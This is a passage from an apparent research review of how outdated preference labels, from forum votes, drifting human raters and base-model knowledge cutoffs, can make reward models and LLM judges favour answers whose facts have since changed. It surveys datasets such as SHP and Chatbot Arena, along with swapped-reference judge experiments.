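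Stack Overflow kept sorting answers by total votes by default. It expected Trending to help more with fast-changing languages such as JavaScript than with stable ones such as C. Three years later, users still disagreed about it. In comments under an answer by starball (2025), in *Do you agree with Gergely that "Stack Overflow is almost dead"?*, one moderator called the Trending order "horrible most of the time", especially on topics with little traffic. Another user replied that outdated top answers are most common on busy topics, where Trending works best. Both could be right, because Trending needs steady new votes.

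### The Stanford filter

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), by Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues at Stanford, contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 communities, on subjects from cooking to law. It includes a pair only if the comment with the higher score was posted later. The earlier comment had more time to collect votes, so visibility alone is unlikely to explain the later one's higher score.

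Ethayarajh explains how the team arrived at this rule in a discussion thread titled *Any Discussion in the original paper*. They first labelled the higher-scoring comment in every pair as better, then measured how much "usable information" the text contained about the label, meaning how much better a model predicts the label with the text than without it. It was zero for both kinds of model they tried, T5 and a version of GPT-3. In all the pairs that were easiest to learn, the later comment had the higher score. According to Ethayarajh, the other labels partly reflected which comment was posted first, which a model can't reliably tell from the text.

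The team wanted to correct for visibility, not for changed facts, but the filter has an effect on both. Whether it removes an outdated label depends on when users wrote the two comments:

| When users wrote the comments | Comment with the higher score | Does the filter keep the pair? | Is the label right today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old answer before the change, new answer after it | Old answer | No | No |
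| Old answer before the change, new answer after it | New answer | Yes | Yes |
| Both before the change, with the old answer second | Old answer | Yes | No |
| Both after the change, with the old answer second | Old answer | Yes | No |

The filter completely removes the accumulated-vote problem, shown in the first row. In the StackExchange example, it would discard the wrongly labeled pair with 900 and 60 votes. But the reward model then learns nothing from that pair about which answer is right until the new answer has more votes.

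The third row resembles the example of the 2023 rater who chose Biden over Trump. Suppose that in 2022 one Reddit user wrote that Trump was president, another replied later that it was Biden, and the second comment got more votes. The filter keeps this pair because the later comment won. All the posts in SHP date from before 2023, so if the answer to a question changed after the data was collected, no pair contains votes for the current answer. The filter can't detect that both comments in a pair are old, because it compares them only with each other.

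The fourth row corresponds to the answers that were already obsolete when posted, as Zhang and colleagues found. If a misinformed comment outscores an earlier, correct one, the filter keeps the error. The team acknowledges that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one.

The filter also discards correct labels. If the first person to reply gave the right answer and readers voted for it, the filter removes every pair in which that comment outscored a later one.

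Herding, the tendency to vote for whatever already has a high score, still affects the pairs that the filter keeps. In a second thread, *Is sorting method considered during data collection?*, one of the dataset's creators cites Muchnik and colleagues for an effect as large as 25 to 32%, but argues that the filter still gets the direction of the preference right because the later comment must have overcome the earlier one's advantage at some point. That seems a reasonable description of what the voters preferred, although the first voters have more influence than the rest.

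The team also recommends training on pairs where one comment scores at least twice as high as the other, since a wide gap is less likely to be due to chance. This is sensible with the date filter, but without it, a preference for wide gaps could make outdated labels more common. The pair with 900 votes to 60 has a ratio of 15, so it would look like one of the most reliable in the dataset.

SHP is unusually helpful for finding outdated labels because each pair includes the times when users posted the two comments, which HH-RLHF and HelpSteer3 don't provide. A researcher who knows when a fact changed can therefore find the pairs from before the change. But the dataset gives only final scores, so the researcher can't separate votes cast before the change from votes cast after it.

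### From outdated labels to a model's scores

All of this evidence concerns labels. Based on it, forum datasets probably contain pairs in which an outdated answer is labeled as better than a current one, but none of these studies compared a reward model's scores for the two answers before and after a change.

The usual accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem. The Stanford team trained a reward model called SteamSHP-XL on SHP and Anthropic's helpfulness data, and it chose the preferred answer in 72.8% of test pairs. The SHP test pairs come from the same forums and years as the training pairs. If a test pair's label is outdated, the test counts the outdated answer as correct.

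The effect of a forum label also depends on how developers train on it. Anthropic's Reddit pairs had no date filter, but Askell and colleagues found that they helped when the model also learned to predict the text of the better comment. This combination worked better than text prediction alone, so the votes apparently carried some information, although Ethayarajh's result might suggest that unfiltered pairs are useless. When they trained on the preference labels alone, the model later did worse than one that had skipped the stage, except when there were few human ratings to learn from. We can't infer from a label alone how strongly it affects the final scores.

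In Anthropic's procedure, the model trains on newer human ratings after the forum stage, which might correct what it learned there. In a small, relevant experiment, Askell and colleagues made up a ranking of 676 symbols, each a pair of capital letters, and scrambled copies of it with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps. They trained one reward model on each scrambled ranking, then trained all of them further on the original. The more scrambled the first ranking was, the more examples the model needed in the second stage to reach the same accuracy. With enough scrambling, models that went through the first stage did worse than a model that skipped it.

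This setup roughly resembles a reward model that has to unlearn outdated votes, if we treat the scrambled ranking as the old facts and the original as the new ones. The result suggests that later training can correct earlier labels but needs more data. A change of president affects very few pairs in a large dataset, so the case with 10 swaps is probably the closest match, and it did the least damage. But the researchers measured accuracy over the whole ranking, so a model could score well and still get the few swapped symbols wrong, which are the ones that correspond to changed facts. The second stage also contained direct comparisons of the symbols in their correct order, whereas a real set of human ratings may include no questions about the fact that changed.

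## Evidence from human raters followed over time

A developer who reuses old preference pairs assumes that people would still choose the same way today. Forum data can't test this, because vote totals don't show whether earlier voters have changed their minds. Some researchers have put the same comparison to people more than once, or followed verdicts on the same pair of models for over a year. Their results show how much ratings change for reasons other than a change in the facts, though none of them set out to study facts that changed between ratings.

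### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors write a prompt and compare answers from two models. They can vote for either answer, call it a tie, or mark both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used the site's public log to test whether people judged unchanged models differently over time. They kept only votes on pairs of "frozen" models, which were either dated versions that vendors publish as fixed, such as gpt-4-0613, or open models with fixed weights. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, from May 2023 to August 2024. They estimated the trend within each pair, so better models joining the site couldn't create a trend by changing the mix of pairs.

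On the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. Since 92% of the votes came in 2024, the researchers also looked at the fourteen pairs with at least 50 votes in both an early period (May to October 2023) and a late one (February to August 2024). The share rose in all fourteen pairs, and the overall share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

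The ranking of the models was much steadier. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model won about two-thirds. In 2024 this share had no trend (0.00 points a month), and the 95% interval for its total change ran from −1.9 to 1.9 points. Over the same months, "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. In 2023 the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points before partly recovering. Few people voted then, and they compared a small set of early models, so the evidence for stable comparisons comes mostly from less than eight months of 2024.

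Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with a threshold. A voter rejects both answers if even the better one falls below some minimum quality, and otherwise picks the better one. If the minimum rises, or the voter starts to notice more flaws, rejections become more common, though the voter may still rank the two answers the same way.

The voters themselves might have changed, for example if enthusiasts came first and sceptics later. The researchers tested this by following individual voters, and by comparing the first votes of people who arrived at different times:

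| Votes compared, always on the same pair of models | Change in "both are bad" (points per month) | Number of votes |
|---|---|---|
| All voters | +1.71 | 1,260,967 |
| The same voter, seen over at least a month | +1.90 | 365,074 |
| The same voter judging the same pair more than a month apart | +2.30 | 11,642 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | +1.25 | 344,524 |
| Easy English prompts with a single question and answer | +1.30 | 314,486 |

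Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from the start. A "voter" here is a network address, which several people may share, but sharing seems unlikely to produce a steady rise in harshness. Seeing a strong model's answer in one comparison didn't make voters harsher in the next, so they probably adjusted gradually. The log doesn't record which other AI systems they had used.

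### Outdated answers as a partial explanation

A frozen model's training data doesn't cover later events, so gpt-4-0613's answers about current events were likely to be more out of date in August 2024 than a year earlier. Some of the extra "both are bad" votes could therefore have come from voters who correctly rejected two outdated answers, even if their standards hadn't risen.

Chen and colleagues can't rule this out, because the log contains no prompt or answer text. Controlling for language, difficulty and several other features of the prompts barely changed the trend, but none of those features identifies questions about the present. The most useful check was on prompts that recurred often. The estimate there was +1.61 points a month, but its standard error of 0.96 makes it too imprecise to settle the question.

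Outdated answers probably explain only a small part of the rise. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected votes on chatbots that can search the web. Such chatbots encourage questions about current information, but only 19.3% of the prompts were factual lookups, and many of those must concern facts that hadn't changed. A large number of answers would have to become outdated to add 14 points to the rejection rate in under eight months.

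Because the text is missing, we also can't tell from the stable ranking whether raters reversed their preferences on the few questions where the facts had changed. If one vote in a thousand concerned a changed fact, and every one of those voters switched from the stronger model's answer to the weaker model's, the stronger model's overall share would fall by only 0.1 percentage points, far too little to detect.

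### Correcting for the shift with frozen models

If standards rise by about the same amount for every model, a developer can measure the rise on some models and subtract it from the ratings of others. Chen and colleagues tested this on eighteen frozen models that had many votes. For each model, they estimated the monthly shift in "both are bad" votes from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that shift from the votes on the model's own pairs. The average trend fell from +1.40 to +0.19 points a month. Seventeen models had a significant upward trend before the correction. After it, three did, and one had a significant downward trend.

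This correction works well for a shift in taste, but it could hide outdated facts, because the reference models' knowledge is aging too. If voters increasingly reject all frozen models for giving old information, the correction subtracts that drop in ratings as well, and an outdated model looks as good as it did when it was new.

Chen and colleagues suggest that fixed prompts with fixed answers would make a stricter reference than fixed models, since the questions couldn't change either. The developer would then have to choose questions whose correct answers don't change. If the set included a stored answer naming Joe Biden as the current president, that answer's ratings should have fallen sharply in January 2025. The correction would treat part of that drop as a general rise in raters' standards and raise the adjusted ratings of unrelated answers.

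### Absolute ratings and comparisons in reward models

Some reward models learn from absolute ratings, such as whether an answer is acceptable, rather than preference pairs. Chen and colleagues conclude that these labels depend on when people gave them, since a voter in 2024 would be more likely to reject an answer that a comparable voter accepted in 2023. They add that mixing labels from the two years may help or hurt, depending on whether the developer wants a fixed standard or the current one.

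When a fact has changed, mixing ratings from the two periods favours the old answer. Suppose raters accept 84.5% of answers of a given quality in the first period and 76.7% in the second. These figures are the shares of votes other than "both are bad" in the fourteen pairs, and they are only illustrative because that verdict covers two answers at once. A reward model that predicts acceptance with the logistic function would score the earlier answers at log(0.845/0.155) = 1.70 and the later ones at log(0.767/0.233) = 1.19, a difference of about half a point for the same quality.

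The reward model isn't given the dates of the ratings, so it can learn that later ratings are harsher only if some feature of the text correlates with the date. A changed fact is one such feature, because answers that state the old fact were mostly rated earlier, and more generously, than answers that state the new one.

Comparisons avoid most of this problem. A stricter rater is stricter about both answers, and a change that lowers both scores equally leaves the reward margin alone. But developers also have to decide what to do with "both are bad" votes, and either of the obvious choices lets the rising standard back in:

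- They can count each such vote as half a win for both answers, as Chen and colleagues do when they calculate the models' strength. Suppose the better answer wins two-thirds of the decisive votes. If 60 votes in 100 are decisive, it gets 60% of the wins and a margin of 0.41. If only 45 are decisive, it gets 57.5% and a margin of 0.30, although nobody's preference between the answers has changed.
- They can discard these votes. The margin within each period then stays the same, but the later period supplies fewer usable labels for every hundred votes. In the same example, a developer would need a third more new votes to get the same number of new labels, so old labels would take longer to outvote.

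Both effects are modest compared with the lag from accumulated votes. Neither would make an old answer score higher by itself.

### How often people reverse their own choices

Old and new ratings can also disagree because people are inconsistent. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured this by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They recruited 1,410 participants for up to five sessions, usually about two days apart, and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them.

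On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight details favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the details conflicted.

To distinguish a change of view from noise, the researchers fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, then checked how well the models from different sessions agreed. Someone whose answers vary while the fitted model stays the same is probably just inconsistent. If the model changes, the person may have started to weigh the details differently. The researchers split the participants at the median for answer stability and for model stability. This gave 147 people with stable answers and stable models, 153 with neither, 49 with stable answers only and 55 with stable models only.

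The groups didn't show which changes were real. For example, people with stable answers came to rely more on whichever detail they considered most important. They might have worked out what they believed, or been tired and looking for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why an individual changed, and that researchers should also collect people's reasons.

The researchers then trained Bradley-Terry models on answers from one session and tested them on later ones. Among people with unstable answers and unstable models, errors increased as more questions separated the test from the training session. This trend was significant for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and narrowly missed significance for the second. The increase was small, at a few errors per hundred questions. By comparison, when the researchers mixed the sessions and tested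 on held-out answers, the error rate for this group was 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable group. Over about a week, then, inconsistency hurt the predictions more than the age of the ratings did, though this could be different over several years.

Choices between chatbot answers may be even less consistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest in which ten people judged the same stored pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% for answers they had first called much better and 59% for those called slightly better. Some of the other 24 cases may have been ties the second time rather than reversals, since the scale had a middle option, and ten people are too few for a precise estimate.

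A developer who asks new raters to check a batch of labels from 2023 should expect many disagreements even if nothing has changed since. A useful baseline is how often people disagree with their own choices from a few days earlier.

If this noise affects both periods equally, it reduces the old answer's initial margin but doesn't change how many new comparisons are needed to outweigh the old ones.

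### Raters who don't know that a fact has changed

A new rating can already be out of date, because a rater who hasn't heard about a change will prefer the old answer. The rating's recent date will then make it look more trustworthy than it is.

Such raters lower q, the new answer's share of the comparisons made after the change. Suppose that a share u of raters still believe the old fact and choose the old answer at the earlier rate p, while everyone else chooses the new answer at that rate. Then

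q = (1 − u)p + u(1 − p)

With n comparisons before the change and m after it, the new answer takes the lead only when

m > n / (1 − 2u)

If a quarter of raters are unaware of the change, the new answer needs twice as many comparisons as before. If 40% are unaware, it needs five times as many. The share of unaware raters should fall as the news spreads.

No study seems to have measured u for a changed fact. The closest evidence is on whether people notice factual errors in general. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 online workers to use web research to check sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Individual raters agreed with high-quality reference labels 75.1% of the time. Taking the most common verdict on each sentence raised this to 80.6%. In a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice, individuals reached 82.7%.

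Combining votes helped less than it would have if the raters had made mistakes independently. In that case, a majority of five raters who were each right 75% of the time would have been right about 90% of the time. The raters probably tended to make mistakes on the same sentences. Outdated knowledge would cause this kind of shared error, and hiring more raters who remember the old fact wouldn't correct it.

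Giving raters an AI assistant doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Jain and colleagues gave some raters an assistant that searched the web and checked each claim. On difficult sentences where the assistant was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts did worse than raters without help. An assistant that relied on old sources could lead even a well-informed rater to give an outdated label.

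These raters had instructions and time to check facts, which people who vote for the better of two answers usually lack. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), an early study of this problem, asked one group of workers to score the overall quality of answers and another to mark specific errors. Factual errors lowered the quality scores much less than refusals did. The workers also found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and missed more in answers with an assertive tone. The models in that study are now old, but an outdated answer can still sound confident because it was correct when the model learned it.

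More recent votes from Search Arena suggest that people often judge answers by how they look. Miroyan and colleagues found that voters preferred answers with citations that supported their claims, but the association was almost as strong for irrelevant citations (coefficients of 0.285 and 0.273). This is a correlation, and the researchers checked citations in only about 800 conversations. Voters might still prefer an outdated answer with several links to a current answer with none.

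Some evidence also suggests that voters reward current information. When Miroyan and colleagues put a model without web search into Search Arena, it did worse than the models with search. They also describe a question about sports news where the voter preferred an answer that cited more recent reporting to one based on Wikipedia. People who ask about the news may be more likely to know or care that an answer is old than paid annotators who receive someone else's question.

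*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) looked closely at a few conversations. Of 50 responses, 12 contained factual claims, and 9 of those 12 had at least one error. Users didn't always notice, and two chose the option with the most mistakes. Another user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda. The sample is too small to estimate a rate, but the last case complicates the formula, because someone can hear about a new fact and still reject it. In such cases u might not fall to zero however long the developer waits.

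### Changes in taste and changes in fact

When earlier and later ratings differ on a matter of taste, it isn't obvious which to follow. Keswani and colleagues consider using the earlier preference, the later one, an average of the two, or neither, and argue that the choice depends on why people changed. A later preference might deserve more weight than an earlier one if it came from reflection, and less if it came from fatigue.

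When a fact has changed, raters' reasons don't matter. An answer naming Joe Biden as the current president was wrong once Donald Trump took office, even if most raters that week still preferred it. A developer can check the new fact and the date it changed against a public record, then correct the label without asking raters to vote again.

The preference drift on Chatbot Arena was gradual and affected nearly every model, so averages over many votes revealed it. A changed fact, by contrast, affects a few questions from a particular date onward, while the ratings of everything else can stay the same. Methods that handle preference drift by giving all older ratings less weight would discount a correct 2023 label about the boiling point of water as much as one about the current president. Stack Overflow's Trending order has the same drawback.

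## Experiments on evaluators whose stored knowledge conflicts with the right answer

For most questions whose answers change, no rater will ever compare the old answer with the new one. The accumulated-vote formula gives no margin for these pairs, because neither answer has any wins. The reward model still scores both answers, based on what it learned from pairs about other questions and on its base model's stored knowledge, which ends at some date.

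Buying more ratings on other subjects may not reduce this second source of lag, but switching to a newer base model could remove it at once. It should matter less where raters have compared the old and new answers many times. If only a few comparisons concern the changed fact, a single training pass may leave much of the reward model's initial preference for the old answer in place.

A model's knowledge cutoff can be hard to establish. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested models on events with known dates and found that a single model can have several partial cutoffs, because different training phases add different knowledge. Some were months or years away from the dates developers had declared.

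Models also seem to treat the end of their training data as the present. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models opening words such as "In 2021 there" and "In 2022 there", and noted the first year for which "is", "are" or "will" became more likely than "was" or "were". Across 13 base models, that year differed from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. Putting a different date in the prompt changed the year models gave when asked in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by their verbs in only 1.7%. Choosing a verb tense is very different from knowing who holds an office, but the result suggests that telling an evaluator today's date may not be enough to make it treat its knowledge as old.

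### No direct test of trained reward models

No published study appears to have compared a trained reward model's scores for the old and new answers to questions whose facts had changed.

The nearest substitute is *RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), which tested 45 evaluators, including trained reward models and LLM judges, on 1,485 preference pairs of answers based on retrieved documents. For one group of pairs, GPT-4o wrote documents that contradicted a known fact, and the evaluator was supposed to score the true answer above one based on the false documents. NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward scored the true answer higher in 84.8% of these pairs. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, a much smaller reward model, did so in 41.3%, which is worse than guessing.

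Stored knowledge helps in this test because the model's training text is right and the invented documents are wrong. After a fact changes, recent documents are right and stored knowledge is wrong, so a reward model that did well here by trusting its stored knowledge could do badly. We can't tell from the scores how many did this, since other documents in the prompt may have supported the true answer. Jin and colleagues also drew some questions from FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time, but their main results combine these with questions from six other datasets.

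*RewardBench 2* (2025) tests reward models on factual accuracy more generally. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which Claude Sonnet 3.7 disagreed. If both models had learned the same outdated fact, they would have agreed on it, and a reward model that had also learned it would have scored well.

A reward model's single score can reflect factual content. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports scores from a reward model based on Qwen3-32B for several answers to "What is the capital of Italy?" "Rome" scored highest, and adding "GA", which changes the answer to a city in the US state of Georgia, lowered the score. But Rome has been Italy's capital since 1871, so the example doesn't test what happens when a reward model's knowledge conflicts with current facts.

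### Judges that reject the answer key

Researchers have studied such disagreements more closely in LLM judges. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave judges a reference answer that contradicted their stored knowledge and told them to grade other answers against it.

The experiments used 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (well-known and obscure subjects) and SciQ (science), plus 452 from FreshQA. Each question had two reference answers, the original and a replacement that differed from it. GPT-4o wrote one answer to match each reference. Thirteen judge models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families then graded both answers against each reference. An answer counted as correct if it matched the reference the judge was given.

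The researchers measured each judge's accuracy under both references, then took the difference:

accuracy gap = accuracy with the original reference − accuracy with the swapped reference

A gap near zero means the judge followed both references equally well. If we treat the original answer as the old fact and the replacement as the new one, a large gap means the judge was worse at grading by the new fact than by the old one, even with the new answer key in its prompt.

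Some replacements were random answers of the same general type. For example, one reference named the actor Bing Russell, instead of the tiger Shere Khan, as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. Others were plausible errors written by GPT-5, such as replacing one famous goalkeeper with another. The table gives results for five judges on FreshQA with random replacements:

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepted the answer matching the swapped reference | Accepted the original answer despite the swapped reference |
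|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.1% | 64.3% | 34.6% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 73.4% | 53.2% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.5% | 70.3% | 57.2% | 16.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 93.4% | 77.2% | 78.7% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.1% | 98.5% | 8.2% |

GPT-4o rejected almost two-thirds of the answers that matched its answer key, but it usually marked the original answer wrong too. If a developer gives a reward of 1 for each "correct" verdict and 0 for each "incorrect" one, the reward is stale only when the judge accepts the old answer and rejects the new one. GPT-4o accepted no more than 6% of the original answers, so it can have done this on at most 6% of the questions. For Qwen-2.5-72B the limit is 21.3%, although its overall accuracy was higher. Most of GPT-4o's errors would have denied a policy the reward for learning the new answer without rewarding the old one.

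Lee and colleagues conclude that the failure is a fundamental limitation of current LLM judges, but their results for GPT-5, the strongest judge, don't support such a general claim. It never lost more than 2.8 percentage points on any of the four datasets with either type of replacement. The researchers are right that larger models in the same family weren't consistently better, but models trained to reason before answering did much better than their ordinary versions. On the FreshQA questions with random replacements, Qwen-3-30B lost 28.4 points, while its reasoning version lost 3.8. However, the reasoning version of the smaller Qwen-3-4B still lost 40 points on SciQ.

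Prompting helped less reliably. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its gap on the same FreshQA test from 32.8 to 21.5 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the gap to 35.0. In each of 50 cases where such reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, the researchers found that the judge had overridden the reference with its own knowledge.

The type of replacement also makes a large difference. A newly elected president is usually a believable answer to "Who is the president?", so plausible replacements are a better comparison for most changed facts than random ones. With plausible replacements, eleven of the thirteen judges lost 2 points or less on FreshQA, while GPT-4o lost 8.4 and GPT-4.1 lost 4.4. These references also contradicted what the judges had learned, since Lee and colleagues kept only those that all thirteen judges considered wrong.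 Much of the loss with random replacements may therefore have come from how absurd the references were.

To test whether stored knowledge was responsible, the researchers took questions that a judge had answered differently from the original reference and made the judge's answer the new reference. On NQ-Open, the accuracy gap almost disappeared, which is good evidence that the judges understood the task and could follow a swapped reference. However, a judge's answer is also likely to be believable, so this change removes both the conflict with stored knowledge and the absurdity of the swapped reference.

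FreshQA classifies questions by whether the answer never changes, changes slowly or changes fast. Judges had more trouble with stable facts, where the gap was larger, than with fast-changing ones, where it was small. They may have learned the stable facts more firmly. If so, they would be most likely to reject a correct new answer when the old one had held for a long time. The United Kingdom had the same monarch from 1952 to 2022, for example, so a judge trained on text from those years might be more likely to reject a new monarch's name than a new league leader's.

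All the replacement answers in this experiment are false. A judge that rejects Bing Russell is disobeying its instructions, but it is right about *The Jungle Book*. It might be less reluctant to accept a real change, which could fit with other things it knows, such as an election date. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) comes closer to that situation by giving judges records of how documents have been amended.

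A judge that always follows its reference isn't ideal either, because references also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found outdated answers in established question-answering benchmarks. It also found that old passages in the prompt often led models to give older answers than they would have without them. When the reference is outdated, a judge that overrides it could be the only one that grades the current answer correctly.

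### Old and new facts in the same weights

A model's training text may include a change of president but contain far more about the previous president. The model could then learn both names but give the old one by default. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, using 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024. The changes came from Wikidata, a public database, and covered heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches.

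The researchers tested four base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each office, they compared the probabilities of the old and new names after two prompts. One asked who holds the office, and the other who held it as of a date after the change. They counted a conflict if the model favoured the old name without the date and the new name with it.

A model might choose the new name after the dated prompt by luck, so the researchers also required evidence that it knew the name. They kept a case only if the new name's average log-probability per token was at least −3 after the dated prompt, which corresponds to a probability of about 5% for each token. Qwen-2.5-1.5B passed this check for 28.2% of the changes and Llama-3.1-8B for 66.1%. Among the cases that passed, the conflict rate was:

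- 4.1% for Qwen-2.5-1.5B
- 7.1% for Qwen-2.5-7B
- 8.5% for Mistral-7B
- 10.3% for Llama-3.1-8B

These models differ in training data and cutoff date as well as size, so the increase doesn't show that larger models have more conflicts.

Adding a date to the start of the question led the models to give the new name in 61 to 81% of the conflicts. The researchers had selected these conflicts because a date made the new name more likely, so the percentages don't apply to changed facts in general. A second experiment provides stronger evidence that the models had learned both names. Without adding any text to the undated prompt, the researchers copied the model's internal state at one layer from the dated prompt into the undated one. At the most effective layer, this switched the answer in 72 to 85% of cases.

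However, the researchers excluded changes that a model didn't appear to know about from the 4 to 10% range, and a reward model that has never encountered the new president can also give stale reward. Across all 8,746 changes, the base models gave the old name a higher probability in 53 to 54% of cases. That isn't an estimate of how often reward is stale either, because it is close to chance and these small models probably know little about many of the coaches and chairpersons in the dataset.

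Conflicts were most common for heads of state, at 6.6 to 23.5% depending on the model. In the three larger models, they were also most common for changes in 2020 and 2021. Llama, which has a later cutoff, still had a substantial rate for 2022 to 2024. A change shortly before the cutoff leaves little time for text about the new office-holder to accumulate, so the model may favor the old name, much as a forum may rank an old answer above a newer one because it has had years to collect votes. Hossain and colleagues suggest this explanation but tested it only indirectly.

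Models don't always favour the older fact. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested whether nine models could choose the version of a law that applied to a case. All nine scored above 70% when the newer law applied and below 25% when the older one did. A reward model with the same tendency would have few problems with current law, but it might penalise a correct answer about a case that the old law still governs.

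A model can also give a wrong name for reasons other than outdated knowledge. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes stale recall, where a model gives a name that was correct during training, from confabulation, where it names somebody who never held the office. A newer base model might correct stale recall without affecting confabulation. Hossain and colleagues had little success detecting conflicts automatically from a model's internal state. Their detectors scored between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

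### Preferences inherited from the base model

These results measure the probability a language model gives to a name. Training on preference pairs could remove the old name's advantage. The best evidence on whether such preferences survive this training concerns values rather than facts.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models based on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those based on Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". In an earlier comparison, the top answers were forms of "Freedom" for a Llama-based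 model and "Love" for a Gemma-based one, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

The difference was already present in the language models, both before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. To see whether preference data would remove it, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss. In a run with about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed for roughly the first third of training, then stopped shrinking. Across runs with different amounts of data, substantially reducing the gap between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models based on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

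The researchers also examined two existing reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs, and found a large gap between them. The models' training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities, which may explain why the gap lasted. The result therefore does not show that 630,000 ordinary pairs have no effect.

Inherited facts could be harder to change than inherited values, because a large dataset is likely to contain many pairs about achievement or relationships but very few about any particular office. But a pair that directly compares the old and new office-holders gives a much clearer correction than a pair that only touches on values. Christian and colleagues compared different model families rather than older and newer versions of the same one. Their experiment shows that a base model's preferences can survive reward training, but it doesn't measure whether outdated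 facts do.

### What reward models memorise

The labels that a reward model learns best aren't necessarily those that would correct its facts. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much training on a particular pair improves the model's prediction for that pair. They trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the data. Each pair was in the training data for 20 of the models and absent for the other five. Their measure of memorisation was

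average probability given to the rater's choice when the pair is in the training data − average probability when it isn't

For example, if the reward models give the rater's choice a probability of 90% after training on the pair and 60% otherwise, the memorisation score is 0.3.

Verhoeven and colleagues used the datasets PRISM, with about 58,000 pairs, and COMMUNITY, with about 137,000. The reward models memorised easy pairs, where people strongly preferred one answer, more than difficult ones. The researchers consider this a poor use of the models' capacity, since a good reward model should be able to judge easy pairs without having seen them.

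Their experiment tested surface features and properties of the data rather than changed facts, but it suggests which outdated labels might last. A rater who knew in 2023 that Biden was president would probably have strongly preferred that answer to one naming Trump. If reward models treat such a pair like the other easy ones, they would probably memorise it. A close choice between two vague answers about the presidency might have a weaker effect on them.

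The reward models also learned which chatbot had probably written an answer. In PRISM, where the answers came from 21 models, this was the strongest predictor of how well the reward model performed on a pair. Chatbots released at different times may state different facts and write in different styles. A reward model could therefore favour a current or an outdated answer because of the style of the chatbot that wrote it.

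In COMMUNITY, the reward models memorised choices by users with no more than a secondary education. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, which the researchers think explains the result better than education does. The reward models had no field for the recruitment round, so they must have picked up related patterns in the users' prompts and choices. They might pick up clues to the date of a rating in the same way, but the date alone wouldn't be enough to identify which facts had changed since.

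### What this implies for a scalar reward model

When few or no preference pairs concern a changed fact, the reward model's score probably leans towards the answer that its base model favours. Hossain and colleagues show that base models can favour an old answer even after learning the new one, and Christian and colleagues show that some base-model preferences survive reward training. No one has tested whether a preference for an old fact also survives. Training reward models from older and newer versions of one base model on the same preference pairs would help settle this.

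Training a reward model to reward accuracy might make the problem worse. If raters consistently choose accurate answers, the model learns to give higher scores to answers that agree with its stored knowledge. This works for most questions, because most facts haven't changed. But when a fact has changed since the cutoff, a model that has learned to reward accuracy better may score the old answer above the new one by a wider margin.

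GPT-5 did well in the swapped-reference experiment, but its prompt included the answer it was supposed to accept. A standard reward model receives only the question and the answer it is scoring, so GPT-5's results don't remove this concern. A larger model or one that reasons better could infer some changes from scheduled events, such as the end of a president's term, but it couldn't reliably infer who won an election held after its training text ended.

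GPT-4o's poor results don't transfer directly to reward models either. It graded answers against false references, often absurd ones, and usually rejected both answers. A scalar reward model always ranks two answers unless their scores are equal, so even a slight preference for the old name makes the reward stale. The size of that preference determines how much it affects the policy, and none of these experiments measured it for a changed fact.

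## Tests that detect stale reward

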